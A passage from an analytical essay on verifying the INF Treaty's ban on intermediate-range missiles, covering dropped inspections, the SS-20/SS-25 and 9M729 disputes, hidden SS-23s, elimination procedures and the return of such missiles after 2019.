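The March plan is a doubtful baseline because it was an opening bid, and few American officials expected Moscow to accept all of it. Even if the talks had stayed at 100 warheads, Washington might have cut its demands once Soviet inspectors at American plants became a real prospect.

When the American secretary of state, George Shultz, raised verification in Moscow in April 1987, Gorbachev offered inspections that went further than the American proposal, according to the National Security Archive. In August Shevardnadze proposed strict inspections of missile sites and factories. Time magazine reported soon afterwards that the FBI, the CIA and some allied governments had resisted the American plan because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove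 our people up the wall". The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said publicly that Moscow must not be able to use inspections to collect American technology. The worry continued after the treaty was signed, and in July 1988 the Los Angeles Times quoted officials who feared that resident Soviet inspectors could eavesdrop on a part of the country where Soviet intelligence had no listening posts.

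On 5 August Carlucci told reporters there was evidence that the SS-25 came from the same plant as the SS-20, and stressed that this made inspections important. Three weeks later his government dropped plant monitoring on the ground that the plant would close. Officials may not yet have known how alike the two missiles' first stages were. But some of the information that undid Oakley's argument in October was already available when she made it, which suggests that some people in Washington were glad of a reason to keep Soviet inspectors out.

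Fear of spying better explains the loss of suspect-site inspections than the move to zero warheads does. A ban doesn't make a missile hidden in a warehouse easier to find, and finding one would prove more under a ban than under a cap, so the right to search the warehouse ought to be worth at least as much. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency comes close to admitting that both played a part. It says that after Gorbachev accepted zero, the U.S. government weighed the value of such inspections against the drawbacks of letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive American facilities and private property, and decided against them.

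Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Reagan, said in a speech on 15 December 1987 that only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, and that giving the Soviets the same right on American soil was not in the American interest (reproduced in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, 1988). He defended the treaty by arguing that hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviets could not test them, train crews on them or maintain their bases without being detected. That argument depends on a complete ban, because 33 legal SS-20s would have given cover for the testing, training and maintenance of hidden ones.

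The best evidence that the ban itself mattered comes from the parallel talks on long-range missiles, which were about ceilings. There the Americans kept asking for checks they had given up in the INF talks. Oakley said in August that they still wanted factory inspections in the long-range talks. In December Nitze reported that the Soviets had agreed in principle to suspect-site inspections and wider monitoring of production under START, which he said were necessary because the treaty would limit numbers instead of banning missiles. Factories for long-range missiles were at least as sensitive as the INF plants, and the inspectors would have come from the same country. If fear of spying had been the whole explanation, the Americans should have been cutting back in both negotiations. The evidence is limited, though, because an agreement in principle commits the parties to much less than a signed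 inspection protocol, and Nitze was trying to persuade people that the INF Treaty's lighter checks were adequate.

The wish for a quick agreement probably affected the timing. Reagan had 17 months left in office and wanted a summit, and *Time* counted inspections as one of two main obstacles to a deal. Dropping suspect-site inspections removed a real dispute, because the Soviets were demanding access to American bases in third countries all over the world. But the Americans cared about more than speed. Soviet negotiators resisted short-notice inspections and wanted time to prepare each site, but the Americans insisted on arriving within hours of naming the site, and the Soviets eventually agreed.

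The move to zero seems to explain why the Americans could drop most of the factory monitoring, and why they kept a small part of it once a permitted missile turned out to resemble a banned one. It explains less about the suspect sites, where the ban lowered the military value of a hidden missile enough for Washington to accept a risk it already had other reasons to accept.

### Who else found the argument useful

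Governments in Asia wanted the last 100 warheads eliminated because they would be aimed at Asia. Edward Rowny, an American arms control official, recalled in a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japan and China both pressed Moscow to accept a global zero. They argued, he said, that the Senate would find zero easier to verify than some other number and that mobile missiles in Asia could be moved back within range of Europe, but they did not stress their own safety.

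Tokyo, Beijing and Washington all had other reasons to want zero, so the popularity of the verification argument is weak evidence for it, though the argument could still be right. Gorbachev may also have been moved by something other than verification. Glitman thought the decisive pressure was the contradiction between seeking better relations with Asia and keeping missiles only there, and he saw the choice of an Indonesian newspaper as a sign of this. At the Politburo meeting on 9 July that adopted double global zero, Gorbachev justified including the shorter-range missiles as a blow to American plans for new Pershings in West Germany.

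### Had the standard dropped?

In August Oakley denied that the United States had "softened or backed off", and promised the most stringent verification in the history of arms control. Reagan made the same promise in September. The Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov welcomed what he called a changed American position. Conservatives in Washington also thought the position had changed, and James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained that the new arrangements did not guarantee against Soviet cheating.

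Oakley's historical claim was fair, since no earlier treaty between the two countries had allowed anything like these inspections. Hackett was also right that there was no guarantee, as Nitze accepted in December. The March plan would have let inspectors look for missiles in places the Soviets had not declared, but the treaty limited them to sites already connected with the missiles. For undeclared places, the United States would have to depend on its satellites and other intelligence.

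Thomas Halsted, a former public affairs director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that even the remaining inspections were oversold. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, written as the Senate hearings began in January 1988, he argued that Reagan had spent years calling earlier treaties unverifiable and so needed inspections to make this one look different. If a satellite picture raised a suspicion and inspectors then found nothing at the site, he reasoned, Washington could conclude either that the Soviets were complying or that they had moved the evidence. He expected Americans to trust the inspections most when they already believed that the Soviets were honest.

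Halsted warned that if both sides eliminated weapons he considered of little military importance, Americans might gain "unwarranted confidence" in on-site inspection as a precedent for other treaties. If the INF inspections went smoothly, it would be partly because the missiles were banned outright and there was no strong motive to cheat. The same inspections might do much worse under a ceiling on weapons that mattered more. He was probably too hard on inspections themselves, because under a ban, finding even one banned missile at a former base would prove a violation. But inspectors who found an empty building would learn no more under a ban than under a ceiling.

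## Where the banned class begins and ends

The case for a total ban rests on the idea that seeing one missile proves a violation, but this is true only if the observer can tell that the missile belongs to the banned class. A ban still depends on a number, such as the INF Treaty's threshold of 500 km. A ground-launched missile that could fly 499 km was legal in any quantity, and one that could fly 500 km was illegal. A satellite photograph can't show which side of the threshold a missile falls on, because its range depends on how much fuel it carries, how efficiently its engine burns it and how heavy its warhead is.

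The earlier worked example gave observers a 10% chance of spotting each of 20 banned missiles in a year, and so an 88% chance of proving a violation. Suppose the treaty also permits a missile that looks similar, and only one sighting in four is clear enough to tell the two apart. The chance of spotting and identifying each banned missile falls to 2.5%, and the chance of proving a violation falls to about 40%. If an honest state owns 100 of the permitted missiles and analysts mistake one sighting in a hundred for the banned type, the chance of a false accusation is almost 10% a year. The ceiling in the same example held that risk to 5%.

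### Names, ranges and exceptions

The INF Treaty defined the banned class in two ways (Reagan Library, 1987). It listed existing missile types by name, so the SS-20 was banned without anyone having to measure its range. For any other missile, it used range limits to determine whether the missile was banned.

The INF Treaty defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, so a missile that could reach 600 km stayed legal if its owner never tested it to 500 km. A new cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. A short test flight was therefore weak evidence of a cruise missile's range, because the missile might have come down with fuel left.

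Once one missile's range fell inside the prohibited band, all missiles of its type were illegal. This rule made verification easier because the parties had to establish the range only once for each type. After that, an observer needed only to recognise the type.

The treaty also made exceptions for some missiles close to the banned class. Interceptors built solely to hit objects in the air or in space were exempt. Each side could also keep up to 35 launchers for research rockets that might otherwise have counted as banned missiles. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States wanted these launchers for its work on missile defence but feared that they could also preserve a banned capability under the name of research. The launchers therefore had to be fixed, above ground and at listed sites, and the rockets could not use stages from the banned missiles. A state could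 also test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a launcher on land, provided the launcher was fixed, used only for tests and distinguishable from the launchers of ground-based missiles. Most of these conditions were meant to make the exceptions visibly different from the banned weapons.

### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The American inspectors were at Votkinsk because the permitted SS-25 looked like the banned SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages, and according to Harahan, their canisters were also similar in size and weight and left the factory in similar railcars. The clearest difference was inside the canister, where inspectors could not normally see. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and inspectors had to distinguish the SS-20's second stage, which was 2.87 metres long, from the SS-25's, which was 3.07 metres long.

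The treaty protected that difference by allowing each side to produce only one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile. The Soviet Union used this allowance for the first stage, so the second stage had to remain distinguishable from those of banned missiles.

To check the plant, the Americans patrolled its 4.7 km perimeter, watched the gate and measured the vehicles that came out. The eight canister openings a year were meant to deter cheating, but they could easily have missed a small amount of it. If the plant had shipped 40 missiles in a year, four of them disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would have had about a 61% chance of finding at least one of the four. If only one missile had been disguised, the chance would have been 20%. The American government therefore relied most on a large X-ray machine, CargoScan, which could measure the second stage of every missile leaving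 the plant.

Inspecting the factory took a great deal of effort. In January 1989 the U.S. Air Force made ten cargo flights to deliver equipment and furnishings for the inspectors' compound to the nearest large city, where it was 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. Soviet engineers built three dormitories and an office block outside the factory gate. Contractors supplied up to 23 of the 30 inspectors. CargoScan was not ready until early 1990, more than a year and a half after the inspectors arrived.

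The first use of the X-ray machine caused a dispute. On 1 March 1990 Soviet officials announced that a railcar carrying a missile would leave the plant, and the American commander asked to X-ray it. The Soviets had objected to the safety procedures and to how the Americans would store the recordings, and had not yet accepted that the machine was ready. The railcar stayed in the American compound until 9 March, when the Soviets moved it out without a scan and sent two more after it. Inspectors saw inside the first canister but could check the other two railcars only by hand, and they saw no SS-20. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

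The resemblance also made bases harder to check, because an SS-20 could be in a garage built for an SS-25. When the United States asked to look at a base, the Soviets had six hours to open the garage roofs and move the missiles outside. The missiles had to stay there until twelve hours after the request so that satellites could photograph them.

The ban would probably have required very little of this monitoring if the SS-25 had looked different. The treaty gave each side the right to station inspectors at a plant that assembled a missile with a stage resembling one from a banned missile. The inspectors at Magna, Utah, were there only because the Soviet Union wanted an equivalent right. If, after the treaty's second year, neither side assembled such a missile for twelve consecutive months, both would lose the right to monitor a plant until assembly resumed.

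### The range of the 9M729

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty banned. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, gave the main public account of the evidence in November 2018. His account appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

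Coats said that Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, which would have been legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km, which would have been legal for a short-range ground-launched missile. In Coats's account, the two sets of tests together gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. His accusation depended on showing that both sets used the same missile, which an observer could not know from seeing only where each flight began and ended.

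Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but denied that it could fly that far. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said in November 2018 that Russia had launched the missile to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had covered less than 480 km. Under the treaty's definition, this flight would establish the missile's range only if the missile had flown until it ran out of fuel, which was hard for outsiders to check.

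In January 2019 Russia showed the canister of its 9M729 missile to foreign military attachés and the press. It said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than a similar missile, the 9M728, because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not add range. American and other NATO officials stayed away, calling the display a public relations event. The Americans added, correctly, that a canister on display could not show how far the missile flew. By then the United States believed that Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile, but satellite photographs of them could not show its range either.

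Pifer (2018), in *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*, proposed getting better evidence by having Russia let American technical experts examine a 9M729 under procedures that protected information unrelated to its range. Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, suggested looking at the size of the fuel tanks. He cited the precedent of another treaty with a limit that could not be checked by sight, a 1974 agreement that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In 1984 the Reagan administration said that the Soviets had "likely" broken it. The two governments then agreed to each measure one test on the other's territory. The American team buried a cable near the Soviet device and timed how fast the explosion crushed it, which gave an accurate estimate of the yield. Further checks based on these results allowed the United States to ratify the treaty in 1990.

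The precedent is encouraging, but the 9M729 was a harder case. The cable measured the explosion itself, whereas an exhibition would have shown only the missile that Russia chose to exhibit. American experts would still have had to make sure it was the same as the ones in the tests. A demonstration flight would have had the same problem, and the experts would also have had to check that Russia had filled the tank.

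The United States rejected a version of the idea in January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the Americans would show that their missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The Americans replied that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure. They thought the flight tests had already proven the violation, so a display would add little. When the treaty ended that August, the two governments still disagreed about the missile's range.

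The Russian complaint about Romania also concerned launchers that looked like others. They held permitted interceptors but resembled launchers on American warships that could carry several kinds of missile, including cruise missiles. Pifer suggested that the Americans open some of the launchers in Romania for Russian inspectors, at regular intervals if necessary.

The 9M729 case took much longer to develop than a sighting of an SS-20 would have, because an analyst who photographed an SS-20 in 2008 would have needed only to recognise it. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a State Department review of 35 years of American compliance reports, dates the 9M729's first flight tests to 2008. The United States did not raise the missile with Russia until May 2013.

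### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The SS-23 was a difficult case even though it was on the treaty's list of banned types and nobody had to prove its range. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990), the Bush administration told Congress on 23 February 1990 that the Soviet Union had eliminated all 957 of its shorter-range missiles. Within days, the East German press reported that East Germany had SS-23s.

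American satellites then searched again and found a launcher, a transporter and possibly a canister, but no missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990). On 7 March the East German government admitted to having 24 missiles and said it was already destroying the system. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have the missiles too. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) puts the total at 72, with 24 in each country.

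The dispute was about who owned the missiles, since everyone agreed what they were. The treaty obliged each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and the official data listed those the two parties possessed on 1 November 1987. The Soviet Union said that it had handed over the SS-23s before signing the treaty and that the three countries were not parties to it. The United States answered that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, because it should have declared and destroyed every SS-23. But Ronald Lehman, the director of the American arms control agency, told a Senate committee "I can't say they are illegal" when it asked him about the East German missiles.

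The date of the transfer therefore mattered, and a photograph could not show it. The Arms Control Association places it two years before the signing. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the Soviet Union had moved SS-23s into East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1984 and 1985. It said ownership of the East German missiles had apparently passed later, but it could not determine when.

The Soviet defence was awkward for Washington because the Americans had used much the same argument in 1987, when Moscow demanded the elimination of West Germany's Pershing IA missiles and the United States refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. West Germany settled the matter by promising to dismantle the missiles itself. The important difference is that the Soviets knew about the Pershings and could bargain over them, while the Americans did not know about the transferred SS-23s. A senior American official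 asked why Moscow had kept quiet about the SS-23s after making "such a fuss" over the German missiles.

The Americans also had a poor idea of how many SS-23s existed. Henry Hyde, a Republican congressman, went through the figures in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990). The Pentagon had estimated in 1988 that the Soviets had more than 75. The Soviets declared 200 when they signed the treaty and 39 more when it took effect. With the 72 in Eastern Europe, the total was at least 311, so the declarations covered about three-quarters of the missiles. A *Los Angeles Times* article of 23 March 1990 suggested that the rest might have stayed hidden indefinitely if the old East European governments had not fallen.

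This seriously qualifies the claim that a ban is easy to verify. The ban made the missiles embarrassing once they were discovered, but it did not help anyone find them or give the United States a legal right to have them destroyed. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs, but in 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia were still refusing American requests to give up their last few, citing cost, the environment and national security. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, other European states gave up their missiles of this kind between 1991 and 2002, each by its own decision.

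### What a usable class needs

A class is easiest to ban if its members have a visible feature that observers can check without the owner's help. The SS-20 had one, but the canister hid that feature, so the Americans needed an X-ray machine and Soviet consent to use it. Observers could not tell the 9M729's range by looking at the missile.

The banned weapons also need to look different from any permitted ones, so the line sometimes has to follow a visible difference even if the danger begins somewhere else. Where a permitted weapon looks the same, negotiators can sometimes ban it as well or require its owner to change its appearance. Banning it can mean giving up useful weapons. If the INF Treaty had banned all ground-launched cruise missiles regardless of range, the argument over the 9M729 would have been much simpler, but both armies would have lost their short-range missiles too. The negotiators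 did accept this kind of loss when they banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, which spared observers from having to tell them apart.

Civilian use creates a similar problem on a larger scale, because it gives a state a legitimate reason to own the equipment and employ the experts. Medium-range missiles have almost no civilian use, which made the INF Treaty's ban easier to define than many others. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans a whole class of weapons, but much of the relevant research serves medicine too. According to the American compliance report for 2010, which Ford quotes, Russian organisations were still doing research with both civilian and military uses. The United States saw no sign that the research had a banned purpose, but could not say whether Russia had met its obligations.

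Finally, the parties need a test for whether a doubtful item belongs to the class, and they should agree on it before a dispute arises. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile's range precisely but gave no procedure for measuring it. Its Special Verification Commission could have devised one, but only if both sides consented, and by the time they met about the 9M729 each had a position to defend. The parties also have to agree on whose weapons count and from what date, as the case of the SS-23s shows, though a ceiling needs that rule just as much.

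### Borderline items under a ceiling

Numerical limits need definitions too, some of them very detailed. The INF Treaty set temporary limits on missiles while they were being reduced, so it had to define what counted as one missile. An SS-20 canister counted as a complete missile unless its owner proved to the other side that it was empty. New START's parties had to decide whether American B-1 bombers still counted toward the limits after the United States had converted them to carry only conventional weapons. The United States exhibited the aircraft to Russian experts to show that they should not count.

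Whether a particular weapon counts matters more under a ban than under a cap. Suppose a state has 650 missiles and bombers under a limit of 700, and the parties cannot agree whether to count one more aircraft. The total is either 650 or 651, and the state complies either way. Under a ban, that one aircraft would determine whether the state had broken the treaty. The parties to a cap can also settle doubtful cases with a slightly inaccurate counting rule, as START I did for bombers. The parties to a ban cannot, because counting a doubtful missile as even half a missile would put its owner over the limit of zero.

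This may be partly why American compliance reports up to 2020 mentioned "implementation-related questions" about New START but always found Russia in compliance. Russia may also have had less reason to cheat on that treaty. Even under a ceiling, a few doubtful warheads can decide whether a state complies if it is close to the limit, as Russia was in 2024. Doubt about an entire type can also be decisive. Under a limit of 700, a disagreement over one bomber hardly matters, but counting a disputed fleet of 60 would put a state with 650 other missiles and bombers ten over.

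## What was destroyed, what was kept and how fast it came back

Between July 1988 and May 1991, the United States destroyed 846 of the banned missiles and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846. Harahan gives the totals by type, and the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* contains the treaty text, which sets deadlines counted from 1 June 1988.

| Owner | Missile | Destroyed | Deadline |
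|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pershing II (ballistic) | 234 | 3 years |
| United States | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 | 3 years |
| United States | Pershing IA (ballistic) | 169 | 18 months |
| Soviet Union | SS-20 (ballistic) | 654 | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | SS-4 (ballistic) | 149 | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | SS-5 (ballistic) | 6 | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | SSC-X-4 (cruise, tested but never deployed) | 80 | 6 months |
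| Soviet Union | SS-12 (ballistic) | 718 | 18 months |
| Soviet Union | SS-23 (ballistic) | 239 | 18 months |

The Soviet Union had far more missiles than launchers. In *Implications of the INF Treaty*, a study for an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals, Arkin, Norris and Cochran (1987) counted 441 launchers for the SS-20, about 124 for the SS-12 and 36 for the SS-23. They noted that American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many missiles and warheads went with launchers of this kind. A limit on launchers alone, like SALT's, would have left the spare missiles untouched. The INF Treaty covered them because it counted missiles, including those in storage. A ceiling can also cover stored missiles, as the INF Treaty's own temporary cap of 200 warheads did.

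### Burning, cutting and blowing up

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), part of the treaty, sets out how to destroy each type. The methods had to let the other side's inspectors count the items and prevent anyone from restoring them. The owner could burn or blow up the stages of a solid-fuel missile, and then had to burn, crush or blow up whatever was left. The Americans fixed Pershing stages to test stands and fired the motors until the fuel was gone. The Soviets blew up their SS-20s at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. The SS-4 used liquid fuel, so workers cut off its nozzles and cut its tanks in half.

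Cruise missiles had to be sawn in two lengthwise, and their wings and tails cut off. For most parts the protocol specified cuts away from the assembly joints, since a crew could easily reassemble parts separated at the joints. An American launcher chassis had to be cut into two roughly equal pieces, but an SS-20 launcher only had to lose its missile equipment, its levelling supports and at least 0.78 metres of chassis behind the rear axle. That left most of a heavy truck, presumably so that the Soviet Union could use it for something else.

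The protocol was also meant to keep either side from learning anything useful from the destruction. For the first six months each side could dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviets fired 72 SS-20s this way. Each side had to space its launches at least six hours apart and could not use the missiles as targets for interceptors. It could collect only the flight data it needed for range safety. Missile stages due to be burned could not carry measuring instruments. The Soviets could still see whether each missile flew.

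Neither side could start destroying its missiles and launchers until the other's inspectors were present, so the United States sent 129 teams to the Soviet Union. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors noticed that some American canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the official photographs. Stephen Boyd, who led the American escorts there, recalled that the inspectors asked about the difference and recorded it without alleging a violation. The timetable kept the two sides roughly in step. The United States destroyed its last cruise missile on 1 May 1991 and its last Pershing II on 6 May. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 on 12 May, about three weeks before the deadline.

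### What the treaty let them keep

Before a missile reached the destruction site, its owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance parts. The treaty therefore required the destruction of missiles but not of nuclear explosives. Each side could also keep up to 15 disabled missiles, 15 canisters and 15 launchers on display.

The most quoted figure about the treaty is that it covered about 4% of nuclear warheads. Those warheads lost their missiles, but the treaty did not require either government to scrap them. The Los Angeles Times' *The Arsenals That Will Remain* (1987) put the share at a little over 4% of the warheads belonging to the two superpowers and their allies, and listed about 44,300 that would remain. Arkin and colleagues counted at least 1,595 Soviet warheads and 396 American ones, a similar share of the two countries' arsenals.

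The United States kept the W84, the warhead of its ground-launched cruise missile. Hans Kristensen, who studies nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, writes that it was redundant before production ended in 1988. The government stored about 400 of them and formally retired them in 2006 and 2007. When dismantlement began a few years later, about 380 were left, and the agency in charge said it would assess the parts for reuse. In October 2018, days after President Trump said he would leave the treaty, former officials suggested the W84 and the W80, which is still in service, as possible warheads for a new missile (Leone, 2018, *Existing Nuke Warheads Might Fit Bill for New INF-Range Missile, Ex-Officials Say*). The United States has since put only conventional warheads on its new ground-launched missiles, so it has not needed either.

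### What ceilings destroyed

When he signed the INF Treaty in 1987, Reagan said that earlier treaties, unlike this one, had simply "codified the status quo" or a new build-up. This was a fair description of SALT I, which froze silos at the number each side had. SALT II never came into force, but it would have required some cuts. When the two sides signed it in 1979, the United States declared 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union 2,504, so its limit of 2,250 would have removed 33 American and 254 Soviet ones.

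START I also set a ceiling, but much further below what the two countries had. According to their 1990 data, the United States had 2,246 deployed missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,500. The treaty allowed each country 1,600. The table compares the minimum cuts that each rule required.

| Rule | Held at the start | Limit | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, land-based silos | 2,672 | 2,672 | None |
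| SALT II, missile launchers and bombers (never in force) | 4,787 | 4,500 | 6% |
| START I, deployed missiles and bombers | 4,746 | 3,200 | 33% |
| INF, ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km | 2,692 | 0 | 100% |
| SALT II, launchers on the seabed (never in force) | 0 | 0 | None |

The two countries cut their forces further than START I required. By December 2001, the United States had about 1,240 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had about 1,140, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the Soviet ones on their territory. The combined total had fallen by nearly 2,400, close to the number of missiles the INF Treaty eliminated, although the two treaties counted different things.

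Some missiles removed from START I's count were not destroyed. According to the treaty's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, START I set no procedure for destroying submarine missiles, or land-based missiles other than those for mobile launchers, because it did not limit how many of these a side could keep in storage. A government could therefore blow up a silo and keep the missile. The United States later built space rockets from retired Minuteman II stages. START I did limit storage of missiles for mobile launchers, because hidden spares were more worrying there, and it required them to be destroyed by procedures much like those of the INF Treaty. A cap can therefore require physical destruction if negotiators want it to.

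A ceiling can also leave a country with almost nothing to cut. When New START took effect in 2011, Russia declared 521 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,537 deployed warheads, both already under the limits. It was 65 over only the third limit, which covered both deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a class ban that took effect in 1997, required destruction on a much larger scale. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. The original deadline was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, confirmed that all the declared stocks had been destroyed. The ban was not the only reason for the destruction, because the U.S. Congress had ordered most of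 the American stockpile destroyed in 1985. The 72,000 tonnes also excludes anything that states did not declare.

From these cases, I think the amount destroyed depends on how far the limit is below what the parties have, whether or not the limit is zero. A ban on seabed launchers that nobody had would have destroyed nothing, while START I's ceiling removed thousands of weapons. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed 1,566 missiles with ranges above 1,000 km. If the earlier ceiling of 100 warheads each had also covered stored missiles, they could have kept 100 American missiles and 33 SS-20s, and would still have destroyed about 92% of the 1,566. They destroyed another 1,126 missiles because the negotiators extended the ban to shorter ranges.

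A ban sets the lowest possible limit and spares the parties from arguing over which weapons to keep.

### The test sixteen days later

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States launched a cruise missile from the ground on San Nicolas Island, off California, and it flew more than 500 km. The missile was a version of the Tomahawk, which the U.S. Navy fires from ships and submarines. Its launcher was a trailer-mounted Mk 41, a type used on American warships. Russia had complained about launchers of this type in Romania.

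The United States had been able to keep both parts because the treaty did not cover missiles at sea. The Air Force destroyed all 443 of its ground-launched cruise missiles, while the Navy kept its Tomahawks, which Arkin and colleagues had described in 1987 as almost identical. Thielmann (2017), in *Can the INF Treaty Survive?*, called this difference in treatment one of the treaty's built-in weaknesses.

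The sixteen days between the treaty's end and the test are a misleading measure of how fast a country can rebuild a banned weapon, because the work began while the treaty was still in force. In *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*, Ford (2025) describes the decisions he worked on at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. In 2017 the Trump administration told the Pentagon to start developing missiles of the banned ranges, with conventional warheads, and to stop just short of anything the treaty forbade. This was legal because the treaty banned production and flight tests but not research. Ford explained the policy to the Russian ambassador on 6 November 2017, 21 months before the test. The United States also suspended its obligations under the treaty in February 2019, more than six months before the test.

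Putting a weapon into service also takes much longer than testing it once. The U.S. Army received its first battery of Typhon, a ground launcher for Tomahawks and for another Navy missile, the SM-6, in late 2022, a little over three years after the treaty ended. In April 2024 it took a Typhon launcher to the Philippines for an exercise. Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile with a range of more than 2,700 km, took longer. The Army planned to have it in service by the autumn of 2023 but missed that date after problems with testing. The Army took a Dark Eagle launcher to Australia in mid-2025. Because Dark Eagle relies on new technology, its delays are weak evidence about whether the ban had caused the Army to lose its old skills.

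### The Russian missiles

Russia deployed a missile of the banned class while the ban was still in force. Thielmann cites press reports from February 2017 that Russia had formed two 9M729 battalions and had moved one from the Kapustin Yar test range to an operational base the previous December. The last SS-20s had been blown up at the same range 25 years earlier.

By American dates, the 9M729 took about eight years to go from its first flight test to deployment. The Americans fielded Typhon much faster, but they started from missiles already in service. Secrecy may have slowed the Russian programme, and Russia may not have been in a hurry.

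Ukraine said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at it since August, and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim because it is at war with Russia. If the claim is true, Russia's statement that the missile could not reach 500 km was false.

Russia first used the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile in the formerly banned range, on 21 November 2024, against the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said it was based on the RS-26, which Russia had developed as an intercontinental missile. The Soviet SS-20 had a similar origin. Arkin and colleagues describe it as a two-stage version of the three-stage SS-16, an intercontinental missile.

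After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by this moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. That December Russia and Belarus announced that the Oreshnik was on duty in Belarus, and in January 2026 Russia fired another Oreshnik at western Ukraine.

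In 2024 the United States announced that it would send Tomahawks, SM-6s and a hypersonic missile to Germany, at first for limited periods. By late 2026 no agreement had replaced the INF Treaty, and the United States and Russia both had ground-launched missiles in service with ranges the treaty had banned.

### Lost missiles and surviving factories

The ban removed the missiles for much longer than it removed the ability to make them. About 25 years passed between the destruction of the last SS-20 and the first reported 9M729 base, and about 31 between the destruction of the last American ground-launched cruise missile and the first Typhon battery. The return has also been small, at least on the American side, where the figures are clearer. A Typhon battery has four launchers with four missiles each, the same as a flight, the basic unit of the old ground-launched cruise missile force. The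 Air Force destroyed enough missiles to fill more than 27 flights.

Both sides also gave up the missiles' crews, bases and support equipment. The treaty required them to close the bases and stop training, though they could use the sites for something else. The Soviet Union had begun moving intercontinental SS-25s into former SS-20 bases before it signed.

Much of the industry kept working. The plant at Votkinsk went on assembling the SS-25. Harahan notes that the owner of the American plant at Magna, which had made Pershing II motors, also made motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman missiles nearby. Engineers who could build a missile with a range of 10,000 km could still build one with a range of 3,000 km. The treaties on strategic weapons helped preserve that ability by letting both sides modernise the weapons they were allowed to keep.

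A stricter ban would also have had to end production of the Tomahawk and intercontinental missiles, which neither government was willing to do in 1987. As Finkelstein warned, it would have left a state that complied with nothing from which to develop a response if the other side cheated. The United States could respond to the 9M729 fairly quickly because the Navy had kept the Tomahawk.

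## Violations too small to see

Under a ban, one confirmed sighting proves a violation, but inspectors may have very little to find. Ford (2010), in *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?*, illustrates this with an example of 16 nuclear warheads. Ford, a former State Department official who had worked on treaty compliance, thought American security might not suffer gravely if Russia secretly deployed 16 more than the 1,550 warheads New START allowed, about 1% over the limit. In a world where no other state had nuclear weapons, the same 16 would be a powerful arsenal. Even a single weapon might matter a great deal if its owner also had a long-range missile.

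Under a ban, finding a weapon is therefore more conclusive evidence of a violation, but missing one may also be more dangerous. How dangerous depends on what other weapons the two sides still have.

### How much cheating matters

At the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze gave a test of effective verification that American officials still quote. If the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect the violation "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side any benefit. A militarily significant violation is one large enough to change the military balance before the other side can respond. James Baker repeated the test at the START I hearings in 1992 and added that inspections should also reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk. David Hafemeister, a physicist who worked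 for the Senate committee that held the 1992 hearings, gives both statements in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

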